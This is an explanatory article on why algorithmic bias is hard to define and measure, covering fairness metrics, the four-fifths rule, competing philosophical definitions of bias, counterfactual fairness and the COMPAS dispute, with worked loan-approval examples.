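# Why algorithmic bias is hard to define and measure, and what single-attribute fairness tests miss

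## How a fairness test works

Algorithmic bias is the tendency of an automated decision system to disadvantage some people or groups systematically and unfairly. Employers use such systems to screen job applicants, banks to decide on loans, and courts to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. A fairness test is a calculation meant to detect this bias. It splits the people in a record of the system's decisions into groups, usually by race or by sex, and compares how the groups fared. US federal agencies wrote the best-known comparison into their hiring guidelines in 1978, and computer scientists have since proposed dozens more. Most of them use the same few counts, so one small example is enough to define them.

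### Scores, thresholds and labels

A lender deciding whether to approve a loan has to guess whether the applicant will repay it, using information such as income and credit history. A classifier is a rule that turns such information into a guess about which category a person belongs to, in this case people who will repay or people who won't. In machine learning, a program works out the rule from past cases whose outcomes are already recorded. The recorded outcome is called the label. The program learns to predict the label, and whoever later checks the classifier counts every disagreement with the label as an error.

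Many classifiers make a decision in two steps. In lending, the first step gives each person a score, which is higher for people the model rates as more likely to repay. One example is the FICO score, which American lenders use to predict default. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses it as a case study. The second step applies a threshold, and the lender approves everyone whose score is above it. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), explains that a decision maker who considers both kinds of mistake equally bad should approve anyone whose chance of a good outcome is above 50%. A lender that loses more on a bad loan than it forgoes by rejecting a good one should set a higher threshold.

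A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law or ethics forbids unjustified disadvantage. The law defines the category, while a dataset only has a column that stands for it. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two. The distinction matters because the column may be missing, or its values may be inferred from other data.

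A lender can rarely settle the matter by deleting that column, because the remaining columns together often carry the same information. Barocas and colleagues give the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which were slightly correlated with being female in the United States. One such clue reveals little about a person's gender, but a browsing history contains many, and together they can identify it fairly well.

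Fairness tests therefore mostly examine a classifier's output rather than its inputs. Hardt and colleagues call such tests "oblivious", meaning that they use only the decision (or score), the outcome and the group. An outsider can run one on a system whose formula and training data are secret, which is often the only option. However, the same paper proves that no oblivious test can distinguish between certain situations, because they produce identical numbers even though their underlying causes differ and most people might call one fair and the other unfair.

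### One hundred loan applicants

Suppose 100 people apply for a loan, and 50 of them would repay it. The lender approves 40 of those 50 and 10 of the 50 who would not repay.

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Would not repay | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The 40 good loans are true positives and the 10 bad ones are false positives. The 10 reliable applicants the lender turned away are false negatives, and the other 40 it turned away are true negatives. The share of applicants who would repay, 50 in 100, is the base rate. It describes the applicants, and the lender has no direct control over it. Four other rates describe the lender's decisions.

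| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate: approvals among all applicants | 50 / 100 | 50% |
| True positive rate: approvals among those who would repay | 40 / 50 | 80% |
| False positive rate: approvals among those who would not repay | 10 / 50 | 20% |
| Share of approvals that are correct | 40 / 50 | 80% |

The true positive rate and the share of correct approvals are both 80% in this example only by coincidence. The true positive rate divides the 40 good loans by the number of people who would repay. The share of correct approvals, also called precision or positive predictive value, divides the same 40 by the number of people the lender approved. Both of those numbers happen to be 50. Raising the lender's threshold can move the two rates in opposite directions. If the lender approved only 30 of the reliable applicants and 4 of the others, the true positive rate would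 fall to 60%, while the share of correct approvals would rise to 88%. The selection rate would fall to 34% and the false positive rate to 8%.

The word "positive" causes much confusion in this field because its meaning depends on what the model predicts. In the loan example, it means repaying. If the lender's model predicted default instead, default would be the positive outcome and the ten bad loans would be false negatives. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied scores that courts use to predict reoffending. There, a false positive is a defendant whom the score marks as high risk but who does not reoffend. That defendant is wronged by a false positive, whereas a reliable applicant refused a loan is wronged by a false negative.

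### From rates to criteria

Suppose a second group applies to the same lender. Each common fairness criterion uses one or two of the rates above and is met when those rates are the same for both groups. In the formulas below, D = 1 means the lender approves, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay, a and b are the two groups, and the vertical bar means "among those with".

Statistical parity means equal selection rates across groups:

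P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b)

The lender passes this test by approving half of the second group, regardless of who in that group would repay. Many authors call the test demographic parity. It needs no labels, which is an advantage when nobody trusts them, but it also doesn't check how well people are chosen within each group. Barocas and colleagues imagine a company that hires at the same rate from two groups but selects carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The company passes the test, but the people it chose carelessly will probably do worse at the job, and its records will then appear to show that their group is less able. This can happen without malice, since a company that has mostly hired from one group may know that group better. Hardt and colleagues also object to the test because, if a larger share of one group would repay, even a lender that approved exactly the people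 who would repay would fail it.

Equalized odds, the criterion that Hardt and colleagues proposed instead, means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0

The second group would need rates of 80% and 20%. A lender with perfect foresight always passes, and the careless company would normally fail, because careless selection rejects more of the able applicants and accepts more of the others. *Fairness Metrics* (2020), a comparison of such measures, gives an invented example of this pattern, in which an orange group has a true positive rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.2, while both rates are 0.4 in a blue group. The classifier's decisions for blue people are therefore unrelated to the outcome. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker version, equal opportunity, which compares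 only the true positive rates. In lending, it holds when people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group.

Predictive parity means that positive predictions are correct equally often in every group:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = b)

Predictive parity would then require that 80% of the approved applicants in the second group also repay. Calibration is a similar test for scores. Chouldechova defines it as people with the same score having the outcome equally often, whatever their group. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a given threshold, because the people above the threshold may mostly score just over it in one group and far above it in the other.

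Equalized odds and predictive parity both concern errors, but Grazioso and colleagues distinguish them by point of view. An applicant who would repay wants to know her chance of approval, which equalized odds addresses, while the lender wants to know how far it can rely on an approval, which predictive parity addresses. When base rates differ between groups, the two criteria generally conflict. Meeting even one of them can be awkward in practice. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) notes that a single threshold for everyone is typically not enough, so the lender would need a different threshold for each group.

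*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposed individual fairness, a standard that compares individuals rather than groups. It requires a system to treat people similarly if they are similar for the task at hand, so it depends on an agreed measure of how similar any two people are.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Real groups almost never match exactly, so a usable test must allow some difference. The oldest allowance for selection rates uses the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. In an example from Raghavan and Kim (2024), *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, a benefit goes to 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants, so the impact ratio is 67 / 90, or about 0.74.

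Whether 0.74 is low depends on a convention. In the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) and three other federal agencies set the line at four-fifths. The agencies would generally treat a ratio below 0.8, but not one above it, as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whatever the employer's intention. This four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, not a legal definition of discrimination, and its official standing is now in doubt.

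The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers, or if a special recruiting drive brought in an unusual pool of applicants. Small numbers matter because the impact ratio measures the size of a gap but not how easily chance could have produced it. In an example from Raghavan and Kim, one firm hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, while another hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. Both have an impact ratio of 0.67, but if the second firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have shown adverse impact against men.

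The ratio and the difference between two groups' selection rates can also lead to different conclusions. If an employer hires 5% of one group and 3% of another, the gap is only two percentage points, but the impact ratio is 0.6, well below the threshold. If a lender approves 90% of one group and 75% of another, the gap is fifteen points, but the ratio is 0.83, which passes. Yet that lender refuses 10% of the first group and 25% of the second, so members of the second group are refused two and a half times as often.

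### Running the test

In a single-attribute test, the tester chooses a metric, such as the selection rate; one protected attribute, such as sex; and a tolerance, the largest disparity that will still pass. The tester then computes the metric for each group and compares the disparity with the tolerance. When the attribute has more than two values, as race does, Grazioso and colleagues use the largest gap between any two groups.

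Suppose the 100 applicants in the loan example are all men, and the lender also approves 44 of 100 women. The selection rates are 50% and 44%, so the impact ratio is 0.88 and the lender passes under the four-fifths rule. The six-point gap also passes a test with a tolerance of ten percentage points, but fails one with a tolerance of five. There is no mathematical reason to prefer either tolerance. If the tester compared true positive rates instead, the result would be unknown, because they can't be calculated from these selection rates alone.

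A verdict of "fair" or "biased" depends on three choices made before the calculation. One is the standard, meaning which rate should be equal across groups and how close to equal it must be. Chouldechova writes that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and a formula cannot justify choosing one rate over another.

A fairness test also depends on the choice of data. The example stipulates who would repay, but a real lender finds this out only for the people it approved. From its own records, it could compute the selection rate and the share of approved applicants who repaid. To compute the true and false positive rates, it would have to estimate whether the refused applicants would have repaid, or rely on some other record for that information.

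The last choice is which groups to compare. The EEOC's guidelines call for records by sex and by five racial and ethnic groups, which makes seven groups if the tester takes one attribute at a time. Barocas and colleagues point out that a tester can always merge several attributes into one, with a separate value for every combination. Merging sex and race this way makes ten groups, including Black women and Asian men. A tester who checks sex and race separately never computes a rate for any of them.

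## What it means to call a system biased

The lender in the loan example approves 50% of men and 44% of women. Two people can accept both figures and still disagree about whether the lender is biased, because "biased" implies failing to meet a standard, and they may have different standards in mind. One may be thinking of accuracy and the other of justice. A third person may use the word only to mean that the approval rates differ.

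### Three uses of the word

In statistics, bias is the average error of an estimate. If θ is the true value and θ̂ is the estimate, then

bias = E[θ̂] − θ

where E stands for the average over many repetitions of the same procedure. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, gives the example of researchers who post the sign-up sheet for a survey near the top of a bulletin board. Tall people sign up more often, so an average height calculated from the survey will tend to be too high, however often the researchers repeat it. A random sample can also miss the true average, but its misses fall on both sides and cancel out in the long run.

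Accepting some statistical bias can make an estimate more accurate. An estimate's expected squared error is its squared bias plus its variance, which measures how much the estimate changes from sample to sample. An estimate with a bias of 1 and a variance of 4 has an expected squared error of 5, so it is more accurate than an unbiased estimate with a variance of 9. Danks and London (2017) point out in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* that programmers often accept this kind of bias deliberately, especially when they have little data.

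In everyday speech and in law, calling a judge biased usually means accusing the judge of breaking a moral or legal norm about how to treat people. Statistics can support that accusation but can't establish it alone. Danks and London mention that women made up 7.8% of American aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists, both far from women's share of the population. Whether either figure is unjust depends on what produced it and on how jobs ought to be distributed. Danks and London think a shortage of women is more likely to reflect discrimination, given the history of the workplace, but they don't rule out that something unfair keeps men out of speech pathology.

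A biased coin lands on one side more often than the other, which wrongs nobody. Kelly (2022), in *Bias*, treats this as a separate, non-pejorative sense of the word. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing such a sense, and Kelly (2025), in *In Defense of Bias*, replies that not every neutral use of "bias" is a misuse. The distinction matters for algorithms because the gap between 44% and 50% is, on its face, only an asymmetry like the coin's, and criticizing a system for it requires a further argument.

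### Four definitions

In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum gave an early and influential definition: a system is biased only if it discriminates systematically and unfairly against some people in favour of others. Discrimination is unfair, in their view, if it denies someone a good or gives them a bad outcome on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. This definition excludes a random fault that harms one customer and a system that consistently refuses people for a good reason.

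Friedman and Nissenbaum also sorted bias by its source. Pre-existing bias comes from society or from the designers' own attitudes. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology, such as a screen too small to show every option. Emergent bias appears once people use the system, for example when it gives written instructions to people who cannot read. Stinson finds these categories too coarse. An app called Street Bump used drivers' smartphones to detect road bumps and report them for repair, but smartphones were more common in richer neighbourhoods. One could attribute the resulting bias to existing inequality, the app's dependence on certain phones, or a mismatch between expected and actual users, so it fits all three categories.

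Danks and London drop the moral condition and define bias as deviation from a standard, which anyone who alleges bias has to specify. A self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh may be unbiased as a model of driving in Pittsburgh but badly biased as a model of driving in the United States. So a listener learns almost nothing from the statement "this algorithm is biased" unless the speaker names the standard. However, Waters and Honenberger (2024), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, object that the definition is too broad. Every crime deviates from a legal standard, and an athlete who fails a try-out deviates from a performance standard, but nobody would call either a bias.

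Kelly's definition is narrower. He holds that bias, in the pejorative sense, involves a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness, where "genuine" excludes mere convention. Kishore (2024), in a review also titled *Bias*, gives the example of an Uber driver who systematically breaks a moral norm by accepting bookings from everyone except Black women. Kelly's account also explains why accusations of bias so often provoke counter-accusations, since each side judges the other by the norms it takes to be genuine.

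The main difficulty is that some systematic departures from norms don't look like bias. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, mentions someone who always mispronounces "Gödel" as "girdle". *Bias*, a critical review of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes a hypothetical basketball referee who misunderstands a rule and penalises the attacking player for collisions that the defender caused. He makes this mistake equally often for both teams, so he is incompetent but favours neither. Kelly answers that he means to sharpen the concept usefully, not to list necessary and sufficient conditions. He adds that typical biases violate symmetry norms, which require people to treat like cases alike.

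Waters and Honenberger base their definition on that remark. They define bias as the violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard, which covers the coin, the height survey and the Uber driver. In AI they find three main types, any of which can be good or bad: error biases, where a model fails to match what it represents; inequality biases, where a system treats groups differently; and process biases, where a system departs from an ideal way of reasoning.

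Their definition is hard to apply because of the words "contextually relevant". A college that admits better-qualified applicants treats applicants unequally, but the Notre Dame reviewer notes that this need not be bias, because the applicants differ in a way that matters. Anyone applying the definition must already know which differences matter, which is usually what the parties disagree about. The same reviewer recalls a football player's remark that his coach, Vince Lombardi, treated everyone the same, like dogs, which illustrates that symmetry is also a weak guarantee of decent treatment.

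### Testing the definitions on hard cases

Suppose a lender's model correctly predicts that members of one group repay less often, and the reason is that employers have long discriminated against them. In *Pseudo AI Bias*, Zhai and Krajcik (2022) consider such cases. They treat bias as a systematic deviation from the truth, so on their view an accurate model may raise concerns about fairness but is not biased. Danks and London would call it statistically unbiased and leave open whether it is morally biased. Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition directs attention to how the lender uses the prediction. Refusing the loan might be unfair, but the same prediction could justify offering the applicant cheaper credit or advice. "Is the model biased?" is a poor question here because a lender can make a wrong decision based on an accurate prediction.

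In the opposite case, the developer makes the model inaccurate on purpose. Danks and London imagine an algorithm that allocates healthcare in a population whose current state is unjust. Its decisions will shape the future population, so the developer might train it on data that reflect a desired distribution instead of the actual one. The model is then statistically biased so that it can be morally unbiased. Friedman and Nissenbaum would not call it biased if its allocations are fair. Kelly accepts that complying with one norm sometimes means departing from another, as the developer does here. However, a hospital that used the same model to forecast how many beds it needs would get the wrong number.

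Suppose that 30% of a country's chief executives are women and that an image search for "CEO" returns 100 pictures. The results would match the workforce if 30 of them showed women, and would represent the sexes equally if 50 did. Results with 10 or 40 pictures of women would meet neither standard, although many people might think 40 a sensible compromise. On Kelly's account, whether the results are biased depends on whether there is a genuine norm that they should reflect the facts, or one that they should show the sexes equally. People who disagree about the norm will see bias in each other's preferred results. The purpose of the search may help to decide, since a student researching the profession needs the real proportion more than a designer looking for an illustration does.

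A medical model can justifiably treat men and women differently. Suppose a disease affects 2 in 1,000 men and 10 in 1,000 women, in a population with equal numbers of each. A model with no information about the patients, including their sex, will give everyone a risk of 6 in 1,000. That figure is correct on average, but it is three times the true risk for men and 40% too low for women. A model that uses sex gives the correct figure for each group. It treats the groups differently, but Waters and Honenberger stress that unequal treatment is not always unfair, and that allocating medical resources by risk may be exactly what people want. Sex is also a reasonable ground in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense. The model is biased only if judged by a rule that forbids any use of sex, and for this disease such a rule would mostly harm women.

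### Whether an algorithm itself can be biased

Some computer scientists accept that automated systems produce biased results but deny that the algorithms are at fault. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, has written that learning algorithms are essentially complex formulas that know nothing about race or gender, so they can no more be racist than the equation of a straight line can. *The Technology of Outrage* (Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord, 2024) sets out this reasoning as a syllogism, the first three steps below. The last two extend it to the common conclusion about data and people.

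1. Algorithms are mathematical abstractions.
2. Mathematical abstractions cannot be biased.
3. Therefore algorithms cannot be biased.
4. If a system's results are biased, the bias comes from the algorithm, the data or the people involved.
5. Therefore it comes from the data or the people.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, took this kind of position in 2020, after a program for sharpening photographs turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. He blamed the training photographs, which mainly showed white people, and wrote that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African.

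Stinson replies to step 1 that "algorithm" has several meanings. Step 3 is true but trivial if the word means only pieces of mathematics, and plainly false if it means a whole decision system, such as a police force's use of facial recognition. Stinson uses an intermediate meaning common in computer science, a set of rules for carrying out a specific task. The same rules can be harmless for one task and discriminatory for another.

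Her example is alphabetical order, which is a fair way to divide people among the queues at a conference desk, where everyone gets the same service. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area used it to assign pupils to online classes and then fell behind in hiring teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese Canadian, had to wait two extra weeks for lessons. In the 2000 US census, 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. The data contained no errors, so correcting the data could not have prevented the unequal delay.

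Step 2 depends on what "biased" means. Every learning algorithm needs what the computer scientist Tom Mitchell called inductive bias, a preference for some patterns over others that fit the same data. Without it, an algorithm could not generalise beyond its examples. Johnson compares it to human vision, which assumes that light comes from above and so picks one reading of an ambiguous picture. An algorithm's assumptions can also cause errors that more data will not fix. Bridewell and colleagues note that a straight line fitted to data generated by y = x² will be inaccurate however many points the researcher collects.

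Stinson connects this technical sense of "bias" to injustice, though a defender could answer that the two are unrelated. The example is k-means, a standard method for sorting data points into k clusters. It places k centres to minimise the total distance between points and their nearest centres. If a large, spread-out group and a small, distant one must share two centres, the method puts both centres in the large group.

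Even when the data are correct, an algorithm can influence who is disadvantaged, because its results depend on the objective it is given. Suppose 500 people live at the start of a road, another 500 at kilometre 10 and 10 at kilometre 20, and a planner has money for two clinics. Total travel is lowest with clinics at the start and at kilometre 10. The ten people at the far end then travel 10 km each, or 100 km in total, and nobody else travels. If the planner put a clinic at kilometre 20 instead, total travel would be at least 5,000 km. But suppose the planner minimised the larger of two averages, one for the thousand people on the first stretch of road and one for the ten at the end. The second clinic would move to about kilometre 17, and both groups would travel 3.3 km on average. Both plans use the same data and differ only in their objective. Which plan is fairer is open to argument, and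 with only ten people at the far end, many would choose the first.

The defender can still appeal to step 5, because a person chose the objective. Stinson agrees that people are responsible, but distinguishes who is responsible for a bias from where the bias is located. An engineer who knows who made a bad choice still doesn't know whether to collect new data or rewrite the objective. Bridewell and colleagues object that many AI researchers believe human minds are algorithms. Anyone who combines that belief with step 3 must conclude that people cannot be biased either, which is absurd. Bridewell and colleagues suggest a more modest claim, that a general learning algorithm has no societal bias before it is trained on any data, though even that assumes that nothing in its initial design favours sorting people into social categories.

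Stinson's main real-world example is the grading of A-levels, the exams that decide university entry for many British students. The authorities cancelled the exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Teachers supplied grades instead, and since teachers tend to be slightly generous, an algorithm adjusted the grades to bring them into line with earlier years. Stinson reports that pupils at fee-paying schools gained on average, while pupils at state schools in poor neighbourhoods lost. Some students fell from an A*, the top grade, to a C and lost places at elite universities, and days of protest followed.

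The model tied each pupil's grade closely to the school's record. If nobody at a school had ever earned an A*, the model could not award one there, however good the pupil. If 5% of a school's pupils usually failed, the lowest-ranked pupil in a year group of 20 would fail, however well she might have done in the exam. Stinson argues that the fault lay in how the model turned a fact about schools into grades for individuals, not in the training data. She defends the data because they included every school's results, and because past exam results are arguably less biased than teachers' grades. She also thinks it reasonable to correct for a school's habit of generous marking.

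The schools' records may reflect class inequality, which would make the data biased, but correct records would not have helped a brilliant pupil at a weak school. The model could predict the overall spread of grades at that school very well and still underestimate her, and it would always err in the same direction for pupils like her. Whether the model counts as statistically biased therefore depends on whose errors the tester averages.

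### Why one decision rarely shows bias

Three of the four definitions either require bias to be systematic or are easiest to apply to a pattern, and a pattern needs more than one case. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A single head is only 1.2 times as likely from this coin as from a fair one, but 60 heads in 100 tosses are about 7.5 times as likely, and 600 in 1,000 leave practically no doubt that the coin isn't fair. A single refusal by the lender is even weaker evidence than a single head. The lender refuses 56% of women and 50% of men, so one woman's refusal is only 1.12 times as likely as it would be if the lender approved women at the men's rate.

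Zhai and Krajcik apply this to a 2015 incident in which photo software labelled two Black people as gorillas. They call the error deplorable but say that one case cannot show that the software makes such errors systematically for a particular group. They are right about the evidence, but their point is weaker for software than for people, because a program will usually repeat its mistake on the same picture and may well repeat it on similar ones, whereas a clerk may never repeat a mistake. The sensible response is to test many more pictures, though the insult to the two people doesn't depend on how often the error occurs.

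Identical decisions can also have different causes. Johnson describes Mary, who applies to three graduate programmes in mathematics and is rejected by all three. One evaluator rejects her because he believes women are bad at abstract thought. Another sincerely supports equality but feels, for reasons she can't articulate, that Mary is unsuitable. The third is a program trained on the records of successful past students, most of whom were men. Mary couldn't tell from the rejections which evaluator made which decision. A correct result doesn't prove that the process was sound, either. A review of Kelly's book in Public Discourse (2023) gives the example of a pollster who surveys only one city, which by luck is perfectly representative of the United States.

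### Why deleting the attribute does not settle the matter

Hiding race or sex from a system does not always prevent unequal results. COMPAS, a program that courts in many parts of the United States use to predict reoffending, does not base its predictions on race. According to *Algorithmic Fairness* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the news organisation ProPublica nevertheless reported in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Whether that gap makes COMPAS unfair is disputed, since the program did well by another reasonable measure.

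One reason is that, as with browsing histories, other information can stand in for the missing attribute. Johnson gives Mary a fourth evaluator, Dr. R, who looks only at test scores and deliberately avoids learning an applicant's gender. He rejects Mary because her scores are low. If women score lower because they have less access to test preparation, and the same wider pattern explains why Dr. R's method tends to exclude them, Johnson thinks one could call the method biased even though Dr. R never knew that Mary was a woman. Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition would also require his reliance on the scores to be unreasonable, which depends on whether the scores predict success in mathematics or mainly reflect test preparation.

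Deleting the attribute can also do damage, as it did in the medical example. Danks and London describe a less clear case, in which gender correlates with a trait that predicts job performance and that an employer may legitimately consider, but that is hard to measure. Using gender as a substitute for the trait breaks a norm against judging workers by gender, while leaving it out makes the employer's predictions less accurate. Danks and London offer no answer, and they doubt that the word "unbiased" has a clear meaning when every available option violates some standard. An employer that keeps no record of gender also can't compare how men and women fared.

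Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann make a more radical objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. Suppose an algorithm for hiring programmers has no access to applicants' sex but favours people who majored in mathematics. Schools and families steer boys towards mathematics and girls away from it. If being male in this society consists partly in being someone whom others steer towards mathematics, then the algorithm is using sex when it uses the degree. On this view, the degree is part of what sex socially is, as well as evidence of it, so no one can remove sex from the algorithm's inputs while keeping the degree.

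### Asking what would have happened to someone of another race

The same idea threatens one of the most popular tests for discrimination, which is to ask whether the decision would have been different if the person had been of another race. American courts have put the question in almost these words. In a passage that Phenomenal World (2019) discusses, the computer scientist Judea Pearl quotes one such ruling, which adds the condition that everything else had been the same. Computer scientists have turned the question into a formal criterion, counterfactual fairness:

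P(D(A←a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) = P(D(A←b) = 1 | X = x, A = a)

Here D(A←b) is the decision a person would have received if her group had been b, and x is everything else the lender knows about her. The left side describes her as she is, in group a, and the right side describes her as if she were in group b.

The question of whether a decision would have been different if the person's race were different has at least two readings, and they can give opposite answers. Suppose a lender approves anyone who earns over $40,000 and refuses a Black applicant who earns $35,000. If we imagine her as white but with the same income, she is still refused, so the lender passes. But her race may have affected her schooling and her jobs. If an analyst estimates that she would have earned $42,000 as a white woman, the lender fails. Counterfactual fairness includes these indirect effects of race, while other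 methods count only some of them. As a second Phenomenal World essay (2019) explains, the analyst draws a diagram of how race affects each variable, decides which routes to the outcome are fair, and objects only to effects along the others. Deciding which routes are fair is a moral judgment that the analyst can't read off the diagram.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, rejects the counterfactual approach to detecting discrimination because of what it assumes about race. This differs from the familiar practical objection that nobody can change a driver's race during a police stop. The counterfactual model imagines two people who are identical except for race, as if race were a detachable property. If race consists partly of a social position, including how others treat a person and where she is likely to live and work, then holding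 all of that fixed removes much of what the test was supposed to vary. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) similarly argues that Pearl's formulation reduces race to skin colour or appearance.

Kohler-Hausmann also argues that "discrimination" is a thick ethical concept, meaning that, like "cruel", it both describes an action and condemns it. If so, measuring cause and effect would not be enough to detect discrimination. An investigator would also need an account of the social practices that constitute the racial categories, and a moral theory of what fairness requires given those categories.

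Defenders of counterfactual tests reply that the tests can be limited to signals of race, such as a name. An employer reading an application responds to these signals, and a researcher can change a name without changing anyone's race. In an audit study, researchers send employers matched applications that differ only in such a signal and compare the replies. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes these studies as widely considered a gold standard for detecting discrimination. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, holds that focusing on signals is enough to preserve the causal model. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) observe that most work on causal inference now treats the effect of race as the effect of perceived race, and commonly equates that effect with disparate treatment, the legal term for treating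 someone worse because of race. They question whether the two are the same.

The reply does leave a well-formed question, especially for software. An auditor can run a hiring program twice on the same application, changing only the name, and any difference in the result is a fact about the program. Interpreting that difference is harder, because a name can suggest class or age as well as race. But a difference that favours white-sounding names would be strong evidence of discrimination on almost any account of what race is.

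Finding no difference is much weaker evidence. A program that never receives a name or a race passes every such test automatically, even if it relies on postcodes or on arrest records that reflect heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods. To object to those inputs, the auditor needs a view about which consequences of race a decision may fairly take into account. Focusing on signals does not answer this part of Kohler-Hausmann's argument.

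## Why reasonable fairness criteria disagree

Comparing outcomes between two groups doesn't require imagining a person as a member of another race. But two such comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system, even when both are done correctly. The best-known example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending.

### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method behind ProPublica's 2016 report. The journalists obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and searched public records to see who had reoffended within two years. They treated any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending. In the table, the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders who scored 4 or lower, which is 100% minus the true positive rate.

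| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of higher scores that were correct | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Besides the gap in false positives, white reoffenders were much more likely than Black reoffenders to have a low score. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, based its reply on the last row. A higher score was correct about equally often for both groups, so COMPAS met predictive parity. Chouldechova also found the scores approximately calibrated by race.

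ProPublica's and Northpointe's figures were both correct, but they used different denominators. The 805 Black defendants who wrongly received a higher score are 45% of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, but 37% of the 2,174 who received a higher score. In its reply, ProPublica accepted that Northpointe was looking at the test from the point of view of its customers, mainly judges, but argued that the test looks very different to a defendant it has wrongly classified.

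The gap in error rates has held up well. Chouldechova also found a large gap with a cutoff higher than 5, a score some critics thought was too low to count as a prediction of reoffending. Criminal history does not fully explain the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how the journalists built their dataset, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the shares in the last row but has little effect on the error rates. All of these figures rely on arrests as a record of crime, which is a separate problem.

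### The arithmetic of the conflict

In the loan example, 50 of the first 100 applicants would repay, and the lender approves 40 of them and 10 of the 50 who would not. Suppose only 20 of a second group of 100 applicants would repay. The lender can give the two groups the same error rates or the same repayment rate among approved applicants, but not both.

| | First group | Second group, same error rates | Second group, same reliability |
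|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Good loans approved | 40 | 16 | 16 |
| Bad loans approved | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Share of approvals that are correct | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% | 20% |

With the same error rates, only half of the approvals in the second group are correct. The lender approves the same share of unreliable applicants in both groups, but the second group has 80 of them instead of 50 and produces far fewer good loans. To make 80% of approvals correct while still approving 80% of the reliable applicants, the lender must cut the false positive rate to 5%. An unreliable applicant in the first group is then four times as likely to get a loan as one in the second. Raising the true positive rate instead would not be enough, because with 16 bad loans the lender would need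 64 good ones, and only 20 people in the group would repay.

Neither policy comes close to statistical parity. Their impact ratios are 0.64 and 0.40, both below the four-fifths threshold. To approve half of the second group, the lender would have to make at least 30 bad loans.

Chouldechova expresses the conflict as an identity. If p is the base rate, PPV the share of positive predictions that are correct, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, then in any group

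FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

The last two factors multiply to give the number of mistaken approvals per reliable applicant, and the first converts this to the number per unreliable applicant. If the lender holds PPV at 80% and FNR at 20% in both groups, the last two factors are 0.25 and 0.8 in each. The first factor is 1 in the first group and 0.25 in the second, so the false positive rates must be 20% and 5%. When PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, the false positive rates can be equal only if the base rates are equal or the lender approves nobody who would default, which makes both false positive rates zero.

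In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so Northpointe could not have met both fairness criteria by improving COMPAS a little. Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS had predictive parity, with higher scores correct 59% of the time in both groups, lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. She thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to give up predictive parity and equalize the error rates, for instance by using a different cutoff for each group.

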